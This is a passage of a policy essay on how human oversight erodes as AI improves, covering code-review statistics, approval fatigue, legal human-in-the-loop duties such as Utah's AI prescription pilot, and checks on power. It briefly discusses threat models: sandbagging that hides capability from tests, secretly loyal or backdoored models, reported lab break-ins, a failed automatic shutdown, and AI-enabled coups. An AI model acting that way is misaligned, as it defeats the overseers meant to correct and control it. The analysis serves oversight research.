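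The change moves the reliance on AI weakness from the user's check to the automated one. A tired user is a poor check on any agent, strong or weak. An automated check works only as long as the agent cannot, or does not, make a dangerous action look routine, and the commands in this experiment were not disguised. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but those people will now get less practice reviewing low-stakes ones.

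Using approvals as training data adds a further risk. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and training on those approvals produces agents whose plans are easier to skim and harder to question. They present this as a potential failure and do not show that it has happened.

### Twice the code, with fewer comments

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to code review inside a company. In June 2025, a software firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

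Output per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

It would be easy to read this as people giving up on review, but they were doing more of it than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end. Applying the percentages to those totals gives these rough figures:

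| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

Human review more than doubled, and the amount of code that no person had looked at still grew about ninefold.

Reviewers were no more lenient with code written by AI. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. The loss of oversight seems to have come more from the volume of code than from trust in the AI. A company can lose most of its oversight just because AI works quickly, even while the AI still makes plenty of mistakes.

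The company had little reason to worry, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects are never reversed and that a larger volume of work dilutes the figure. The reversal rate is also almost useless for detecting a harm that might happen once in 100,000 changes.

Evidence from public code repositories for AI research is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review in these repositories generally fell as signs of automation increased. AI-written changes typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among contributors classed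 as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a developer survey, did not support the idea that using AI for code review removes the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. But this doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it.

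### Companies that want approval back

Companies do not seem to have grown steadily more willing to let agents work alone as AI has improved. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's trade polls of firms that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% already let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were building towards it within a year. In August, the combined share fell to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

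The July break-ins by models at OpenAI and Anthropic may have contributed to this, although we can't tell from the survey. Firms also had reasons from their own experience. Among those that test their AI before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year.

That figure suggests that checking does not decline steadily because managers respond to failures they can see. A bad month can lead them to restore a check that had gradually weakened over several good ones. This is encouraging for now, but the renewed caution depends on AI continuing to fail visibly. If failures become rare or hard to notice, the same managers would have less reason to insist on checks.

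The survey supports little more than this. It had 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them at firms with agents, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The respondents in the two months were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, not random samples. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools supposedly rose from 31% to 59% in a single month, which is very fast for corporate software and suggests that the groups may have been quite different. Plumb notes that willingness also fell among people with the final say on purchases, from 88% to 61%, so the larger share of such people in August does not explain the fall.

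A firm could say in good faith that it intends to keep human approval, yet have a reviewer who approves 97% of requests without reading them.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

Collins argues that losing human review, which this section has so far treated as a loss of safety, can be an improvement, and he cites the recruiters as evidence. When professional recruiters worked with an AI that was right 85% of the time, their decisions were right about 74% of the time. "We should remove them from simple prediction tasks like this," Collins concludes. Even recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong overruled it often enough to lower accuracy to about 85%.

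When an AI makes few mistakes, a human reviewer can add more errors than they remove. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the AI's errors but also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 10,000 items at a 10% error rate, the reviewer removes 800 errors and adds 180. At a 0.1% error rate, the same reviewer removes 8 errors and adds about 200, so nearly all the remaining errors are the reviewer's. With these figures, review increases the total number of errors once the AI's error rate drops below about 2.4%.

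*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what most reviewers do.

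Anthropic's 2026 experiment allows a similar comparison for coding agents. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had let through. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

This is a strong objection to keeping a person in place merely because a person has always been there. But it has limits. Collins could say that the AI was right 85% of the time only because someone had independent test scores to compare it with. Most real work has no such scores, and an employer who removes the reviewers may also lose the means of finding out how accurate the AI is.

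The other limit is that a good average is weak evidence about rare disasters. A fraudster could still manipulate an AI system that is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary invoices, or the system could pursue an aim of its own on the one occasion when it matters. A reviewer who adds 200 small errors and prevents one catastrophe may be worth having. But that case needs evidence that the reviewer would prevent the catastrophe, and the testers' 5% late in a session is not promising.

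### What a person can still contribute

Whether to keep a person involved depends on what the person is there to do, since only some roles require being better than the AI at the task.

Catching errors is the most demanding part of oversight. A reviewer who is weaker than the system can still help if they make different mistakes. If two checks each miss 10% of problems and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of problems get past both, but if they miss the same problems, the second check adds nothing. Anthropic's testers added little, because they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that auto mode missed. People are more likely to add something when they know things the system doesn't, such as that a customer has just died or that a supplier's director is under investigation. This advantage will probably shrink as AI systems gain access to more of a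 company's records and conversations.

A person can be held accountable for a decision even if they are no more accurate than the AI. A named manager who has to answer for the decision gives injured people someone to complain to, and has a personal reason to ask whether the system is fit for the job. Some laws require a reviewer partly for this purpose. This works only if the manager has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse to approve a decision. Otherwise the company can blame the manager, but the decision is no safer.

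An AI cannot replace a person's consent, however skilled it becomes. Even if a system predicts the outcome of an operation better than any surgeon, the patient still decides whether the risk is worth taking. Something similar may explain one of the more hopeful findings from Claude Code, that users who approved 97% of individual commands rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most people can tell whether a plan is what they wanted, though few can judge a line of code at a glance.

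Stopping a system takes less expertise than correcting it. Pausing the work by mistake usually causes only a delay, while overruling a good answer creates an error. Stopping can still be dangerous in some jobs, such as running a power grid or an operating theatre. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, a person ended the run by hand without having to understand the research question the model was working on. That person did need an alert, a working control and the authority to use it. If people rarely have cause to stop an AI system, all of these can decay unnoticed, and so can their willingness to interrupt a system that has been right for years.

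## Which laws would still keep humans involved if AI could do the job?

Laws require a person to take part in a decision for three main reasons. The first is to catch mistakes, as when a second nurse checks a drug dose. The second is to make someone answerable, as when a director signs the company's accounts. The third is that the decision belongs to that person, as with voting, where a machine should not cast the ballot even if it could predict every vote perfectly.

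Better AI removes the need for human checks that exist to catch mistakes. It doesn't remove the need for someone whom injured people can hold responsible, or for voters to make their own choices. Few laws state why they require a human, and many have more than one reason. A useful test is to ask why anyone would still want a person there if the AI never made a mistake.

### Europe's duty of human oversight

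Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the broadest legal requirement of this kind. It requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Most of this is about mistakes, but the reference to fundamental rights goes further. A rejected job applicant, for example, may reasonably want a person to consider the application even if the AI would reach the same decision.

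Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no exemption for systems that have proved accurate, so the duty of human oversight would still apply to an AI that could do the whole job. The amount of oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A company with years of good results could therefore argue for lighter oversight, though greater autonomy would weaken that argument.

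The article also requires that the system let the overseer understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The overseer must also be able to reject an output or stop the system. Rejecting and stopping mainly take authority, but the other tasks require understanding, which gets harder as the system improves.

A loan officer might oversee a credit model that weighs hundreds of variables better than she can. She can still refuse to follow it or switch it off, but she may not be able to tell whether a particular rejection is an anomaly. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this helps only if such people exist.

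No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for most of the listed high-risk uses now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The first of these delays lasts 16 months. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about twentyfold in that time. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If a supplier switches such a system to a much stronger model, it may therefore stay exempt unless regulators count the switch as a significant design change.

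### Decision support that a doctor can check

Since 2016, US federal law has exempted some medical decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

This works well for a program that warns of a drug interaction and cites the guideline, because a doctor can look it up. It works less well for a system that draws on far more evidence than any doctor could read, because the doctor may be unable to dispute its reasons even when they are clearly displayed. The exemption also depends on how the developer intends doctors to use the product, so it would not automatically end if doctors came to rely on the product more.

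If the software lost the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate it as a device. That wouldn't require a person's involvement either, because the FDA can authorise devices that work without a clinician's interpretation. It did so in 2018 for software that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes.

### Utah's shrinking physician review

The rules on who may prescribe are a firmer barrier. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived those requirements for a pilot, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

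The state announced the pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, a health technology company. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, from a list of about 190 common drugs. It may not start a treatment, change one or renew controlled substances, and it has to pass complicated cases to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how physician review shrinks:

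| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts give different figures. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cited a report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be many more. The office's director can amend the schedule in writing, so the level of review depends on an official's decision rather than a statute.

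Utah does not intend the numbers alone to move the AI automatically from one phase to the next. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that the AI had to demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before moving on. The agreement's review schedule lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score.

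If physicians find no serious error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. If they find none in all 1,250 patients, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 420. Samples of this size can show that the AI handles routine renewals about as well as doctors do, but they cannot rule out a rare and serious harm. In phase three, at least nine in ten harmful renewals would reach the patient without a physician reviewing them, unless the AI, the pharmacist or the patient asked for a physician's review.

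Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only cases the first physician had questioned.

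Even so, 91% may be a good result, because doctors disagree with each other too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

The AI's clearest fault was that it was too cautious. Physicians thought that 31% of the cases it declined to renew should not have gone to a doctor, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would be reasonable, but the tuned system would differ from the one the physicians had reviewed. The schedule is based on the number of patients, regardless of which version of the system handled them.

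In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This was a fair answer for the time being, but it relied on the safeguard that the pilot is designed to reduce. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so the state had not hurried. However, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the programme had grown to include pilots by four companies, and two health systems had signed on.

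### Who answers for a renewal?

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine was about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as reaching an answer. The American College of Physicians objected more specifically that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition.

An AI might eventually notice problems in a patient as well as a doctor does. Doctronic's AI already has to ask about new symptoms, side effects and recent test results. But even a perfect record in the pilot would not settle who should be held accountable for the first patient harmed afterward.

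The agreement leaves patients free to use any legal remedy against Doctronic. But Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules, including some on unprofessional conduct, against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. A doctor's name can therefore remain on the prescription without much of the professional risk that made it meaningful.

A company may be better able than an individual doctor to pay for an injury, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. It is less certain whether patients could collect. In *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, health law professor Michelle Mello pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The State of Utah later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements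 to the pilot. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello added that courts had not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody had asked them to yet.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each strike.

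A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding to send out a weapon that finds its own targets for several hours. The United States has told other governments that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level of human judgment suits every situation.

The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These safeguards mainly guard against malfunction, so a more reliable weapon would pass them more easily. The people who authorise an attack would still be responsible for following the law of war, however well the weapon works.

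Anthropic's contracts set stricter limits than the directive. In February 2026, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to drop the company, to label it a supply chain risk, and to use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

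Anthropic's chief executive gave his reasons in a public statement. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, made three points about weapons:

- Frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" today to power fully autonomous weapons.
- Without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be trusted to show the critical judgment of trained troops.
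- They need guardrails that don't yet exist.

The point about reliability would no longer apply if models became reliable, and Anthropic had offered to help the department make them so. The point about judgment is also mostly about ability, since a future system might weigh a doubtful target as carefully as a good soldier would. The need for guardrails is the most durable of the three, because someone has to build them however capable the model is, but the department could still meet that condition one day.

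None of the three is a claim that only a person should decide to kill. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic objected to using them now. That may have been a sensible way to argue with a military customer, who can do something about unreliability but might reject a moral principle. It also means that Anthropic could drop its objection if it changed its mind only about the technology.

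Unlike objections based on AI's weakness, the objection to mass domestic surveillance grows stronger as models improve. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and warned that powerful AI can assemble scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

The department's demand also raised the separate question of whether a supplier should set these limits. Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. A limit that exists only in one company's contract lasts only while the government needs that company. If a rival offers a comparable model for any lawful use, the only human involvement left is what the law and the department's own policy require.

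### The decision to use nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, which depends on the limits of today's technology, their statement would apply however capable AI became.

People want a human to make the decision to launch nuclear weapons partly because they fear error. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A perfect warning system wouldn't need someone like Petrov to check it, but few people would want it to start a nuclear war by itself.

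The statement is still a weak protection because it is a political commitment with no inspections or penalties, and later leaders can abandon it. It also covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president with ten minutes to respond might be relying on an AI system's account of events and its list of options. The president would have control in the sense the statement requires, but might have no way to tell whether the account was right.

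### Frontier AI laws and developers' own thresholds

Laws on the most advanced models, by contrast, are supposed to increase safeguards as models become more capable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they test whether a model has reached them, and what they do if it has. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write.

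SB 53 relies on capability thresholds, so it doesn't assume that AI will keep making mistakes, but it lets developers choose the thresholds. Suppose two companies build equally capable models. One promises extra safeguards when a model can help a novice make a weapon, and the other only when it can help an expert. The same test result could require only one of them to act, and both could be complying with the law.

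The developer also judges whether a model has reached a threshold. Such judgments can be disputed, as METR's review of Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed. If tests understate what a model can do, because of poor elicitation or sandbagging, the developer never applies the safeguards it promised for a stronger model.

Neither law generally requires a person to approve what an AI system does. SB 53 mentions human oversight in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model causing mass casualties through a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A developer has to consider that risk in its framework, but it can respond with automated monitoring alone.

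### Work that no law reserves for people

Some rules keep people involved by accident. When legislators required a physician to authorise prescriptions, they were choosing between physicians and other people, since no machine could do the job. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that some applicants seek a waiver for something current law forbids, arguing that legislators probably never meant to block it, given the nature of the technology.

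Legislators who wrote an old law may well not have meant to prohibit AI from doing the work, but if they never considered the question, they didn't mean to permit it either. An official who grants a waiver because the law wasn't aimed at AI is making a new decision about whether the work needs a person, even if the waiver looks like a technical correction.

Most office work lacks even this accidental protection. No general law requires a person to read a company's software before release, reconcile its invoices or choose which experiments a laboratory runs next. People did these tasks because machines couldn't. A company that hands all of them to AI usually needs no waiver, so regulators get no chance to ask what else those people were doing.

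Other laws still apply to the results. A company remains liable if its software injures someone or its accounts are false, and a director may still have to sign those accounts. But these laws hold someone responsible after the harm, without requiring that anyone could have prevented it. Article 14 does require human oversight while a system is running, but only for uses on the EU's high-risk list. The Commission can add to that list, but it first has to notice that a job no longer needs people.

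### The case for letting review shrink

Utah regulators would dispute that shrinking review is a flaw. The Utah Department of Commerce deliberately ties each reduction in review to demonstrated safety, requires monthly reports, and can change or cancel the pilot at any time. Boyd has also warned of regulators getting stuck, in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026).

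Keeping a person involved takes physician time that could be spent seeing other patients. Doctronic noted in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county. For a second pilot, in psychiatric renewals, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy estimated that up to 500,000 residents lacked adequate access to mental health care. If the AI handled 100,000 renewals a month and a physician spent three minutes on each, that would take 5,000 hours a month, or the full working time of about 30 doctors.

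The existing system is also a modest standard to beat. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, as Doctronic noted in its proposal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) used the information clinicians ordinarily have for renewals as its comparison when considering whether the AI should need access to patients' full health records. Once a system is accurate enough, reviewers can add more errors than they remove, so a permanent review requirement could make patients less safe as well as making them wait.

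These are good arguments for reducing review meant to catch routine mistakes. But agreement with physicians is easy to measure, so people may rely on it even for questions it can't settle. A high rate of agreement on honest requests is weak evidence of how the system handles dishonest ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that an outside team found potential vulnerabilities when it tested Doctronic's system by attacking it, though the office judged that guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

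Approvals can also spread faster than the evidence for them. Mello told Stanford Law School that most of the drugs in the pilot were low risk, but warned that approving one use of AI in health care quickly leads to a much larger presence than anyone first envisioned. Utah asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

Utah is at least considering what could replace a doctor's accountability. The same presentation outlines four long-term ways to regulate clinical AI, only one of which expressly places the AI under a physician's oversight. Another would license the AI much as the state licenses a physician, with a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. The state could then suspend a dangerous system everywhere at once, which goes further than disciplining one doctor. But it might be very reluctant to do so if thousands of patients had come to depend on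 the system and few doctors were free to take them back.

Legislators could make it easier to decide whether AI can replace a person by writing down why a rule requires one. Evidence that the AI is accurate can justify ending a requirement meant to catch mistakes. But if the requirement exists so that someone answers for the decision, officials would first have to show who will answer for it instead. If the rule gives no reason, officials may treat a good accuracy record as enough to end the requirement.

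## Which checks on power depend on needing people's work?

A ruler who wants to arrest a thousand opponents needs police to make the arrests, clerks to draw up the lists and guards to hold the prisoners. Any of them may refuse, warn the victims or tell a journalist. A chief executive who wants to hide a fraud needs accountants, and faces the same problem. AI could remove this check in four steps:

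1. People with power need others to carry out their orders.
2. Those others can refuse, leak or strike, so leaders avoid giving orders that too many people would resist.
3. AI that can do the work removes the need for them.
4. The check then disappears, even if every law stays the same.

A country relies on AI weakness when a check on power depends on AI being unable to replace the people whose cooperation is needed. The constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models says that "the need for cooperation acts as a natural check" on illegitimate power.

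The check can weaken long before AI replaces everyone. Suppose each person who knows about an unlawful plan has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others.

| People the plan needs | Chance that at least one leaks it |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 5 | 5% |

A leader who needs only five people can also choose the five most loyal, which further lowers the chance that someone refuses. Strikes and mutinies don't follow this formula, because they need many people to act together and each refusal encourages others. But they too become harder to organise when most of the workforce is software.

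### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways a small group could use AI to take control of a country.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally instead of to the law. This is the most direct way that replacing people could remove the check they provided.

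Someone could also build a secret loyalty into an AI system, for example by training a model to serve one company executive while it behaves normally in tests. If governments and armies then adopted the model, the executive could gain influence over all of them without giving soldiers an order they could refuse.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. The leaders of an AI company might be able to use such a system before anyone outside had anything comparable. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff, without any people who might object.

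Automated forces also create an opening for hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack can give the attacker control of an enemy's military power as well as disable it. A hacker might take over an army's drones this way, whereas hacking the army's payroll would not give them control of its soldiers.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and economies need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

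They describe three ways in which states depend on citizens. Governments need taxes from people's work, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They need police and soldiers, who may refuse orders and whose families live among the public. They also need officials and judges, who use their own discretion when applying the law. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence at once.

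Competition would drive the shift from people to AI. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear losing to its rivals in the same way. The winners can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that favour further automation. Workers who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, so fewer people will be able to do the job if anyone later wants them back.

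Life might improve for a long time while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues imagine less crime, better public services and rising incomes, while citizens gradually become less able to influence any of it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar end point, in which people keep their votes and formal authority but actual power has moved elsewhere.

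Opponents of a coup know what to resist because it has culprits and usually a date, but gradual disempowerment may have neither. A coup also leaves a few people in charge, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that under gradual disempowerment everyone could eventually lose control, including the people who benefited at first.

### What soldiers did in Seoul and Beijing

South Korea's December 2024 crisis is a good test of whether refusal matters. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal the decree (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). Martial law ended after about six hours.

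Delury (2025), in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, credits the country's institutions with defeating President Yoon. The legislature ended martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. But lawmakers had to enter the chamber to vote. In its judgment, the court attributed the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. A force that did exactly what Yoon ordered might have prevented the vote.

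Other parts of the episode show how unreliable refusal can be. Troops did go to parliament. Several ministers later testified that Yoon had told them his decision rather than asking for their views, and he went ahead. Weeks later, he used presidential security forces to resist arrest, so at least some of his guards were still willing to help him.

In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, but his refusal did not stop the crackdown. The authorities removed him, other officers led the army into the city, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

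Refusal therefore protects people only when a leader runs out of others who will obey. China's leaders had plenty of other officers, while Yoon had only a few hours and soldiers who were slow to carry out his orders. An AI force that obeyed every order would give any leader an unlimited supply of replacements for people who refused.

### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues also cite rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil sales instead of taxes on their citizens. These governments need less from the public and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If taxes on AI companies paid for most of a government's budget, it might treat its citizens similarly.

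*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. The paper wrongly claims that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on public services and jobs. These countries show that people can live fairly well under a government that doesn't need their taxes and still have very little say in how it rules.

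Researchers dispute whether oil causes autocracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts, in some cases back to the 1800s, and found that oil and mineral wealth did not make them less democratic in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took much more of the oil money from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

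Norway's experience is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions. But an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks. Its history shows only what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, because no country has yet stopped needing their work as well.

### Why routine competence may not be enough

A ruler most needs to replace workers when they refuse to work, which usually happens in a crisis. AI systems that can do their jobs under normal conditions might fail then.

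At South Korea's parliament, an automated force would have had to deal with lawmakers, staff and a crowd trying to get past it, in a situation nobody had rehearsed, while commanders and politicians disputed whose orders were lawful. A machine that patrols a military base well might be useless there. Similarly, if AI handles 95% of a tax office's cases and people handle the difficult 5%, those people can still cause serious trouble by going on strike.

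AI's weakness at novel tasks helps preserve the power of soldiers and officials to refuse, because a leader who dismisses them too early risks having nobody competent when things go wrong.

This protection has limits. A few loyal people could handle the unusual cases while AI does the rest. A ruler who doesn't care about casualties can also use cruder machines, because they don't need the judgment that police need to clear a building without hurting anyone. And models' rapid progress on unfamiliar games suggests that AI's weakness in unusual cases could disappear quickly.

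### Checks that don't depend on work

Many people have political influence without doing paid work. Pensioners, for example, vote in large numbers, so politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. Courts can also rule against a government, and property owners can sue it, without threatening to withhold their work.

These checks still need someone to enforce them. If a president ignores a court, the judges depend on police and officials to obey the court rather than the president. Pensioners' votes count because thousands of people run elections honestly and a losing government's staff stop taking its orders. If AI replaced those people, courts and elections could continue without the power to make anyone comply. Authoritarian rulers often find such institutions useful. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research that includes the view that these rulers use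 institutions to consolidate power instead of abolishing them.

Rival powers could still check a government after full automation. A government might hesitate to abuse its AI systems if another country, or several companies, had systems just as strong. A foreign rival has little reason to defend another country's voters, but it may have more reason to want that country's soldiers to stay in control of its weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep this human control.

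Ownership is another possible source of power. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if wages disappear, people will still own capital, and governments can tax the income AI systems generate. He expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials, and doubts that everyone would lose it. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China could be disempowered if truthful AI advisers were warning them. His rough guess is that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

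Davidson's argument is persuasive about the people at the top but gives everyone else little reassurance. If most citizens own shares in AI companies, they may stay well off, but a share gives them less leverage than a job. Workers can stop work they object to, but a company carries on when small shareholders sell their shares in protest. A government that no longer fears its citizens could also take the shares away.

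Spreading access to the AI itself has different risks, because dangerous uses become harder to monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe. It also says that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment needs to explain why attempts to correct the problem would fail.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that each means of correction weakens the others as it fails. For example, voters might try to protect workers, but companies that no longer need workers would have more money to influence the vote. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this leaves out organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better placed to organise than those workers were. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different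 speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

The theory leaves out resistance, which is a serious omission, but Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood writers had more success in 2023, when they went on strike while studios still needed them and won limits on the studios' use of AI. People have the best chance of winning lasting protections while their work is still hard to replace.

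### Could AI refuse instead?

Developers could try to build AI systems that refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, as human workers can. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request. If this worked, a would-be dictator who replaced an army with AI would face the same refusals as from human soldiers.

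If soldiers refuse an order, a leader has to persuade or replace them individually because each makes their own decision. Copies of an AI model may all make the same decision. That could make their refusal unusually firm, but whoever controls the model's training could remove the tendency to refuse from every copy at once. A leader could also choose a different model that was never trained to refuse.

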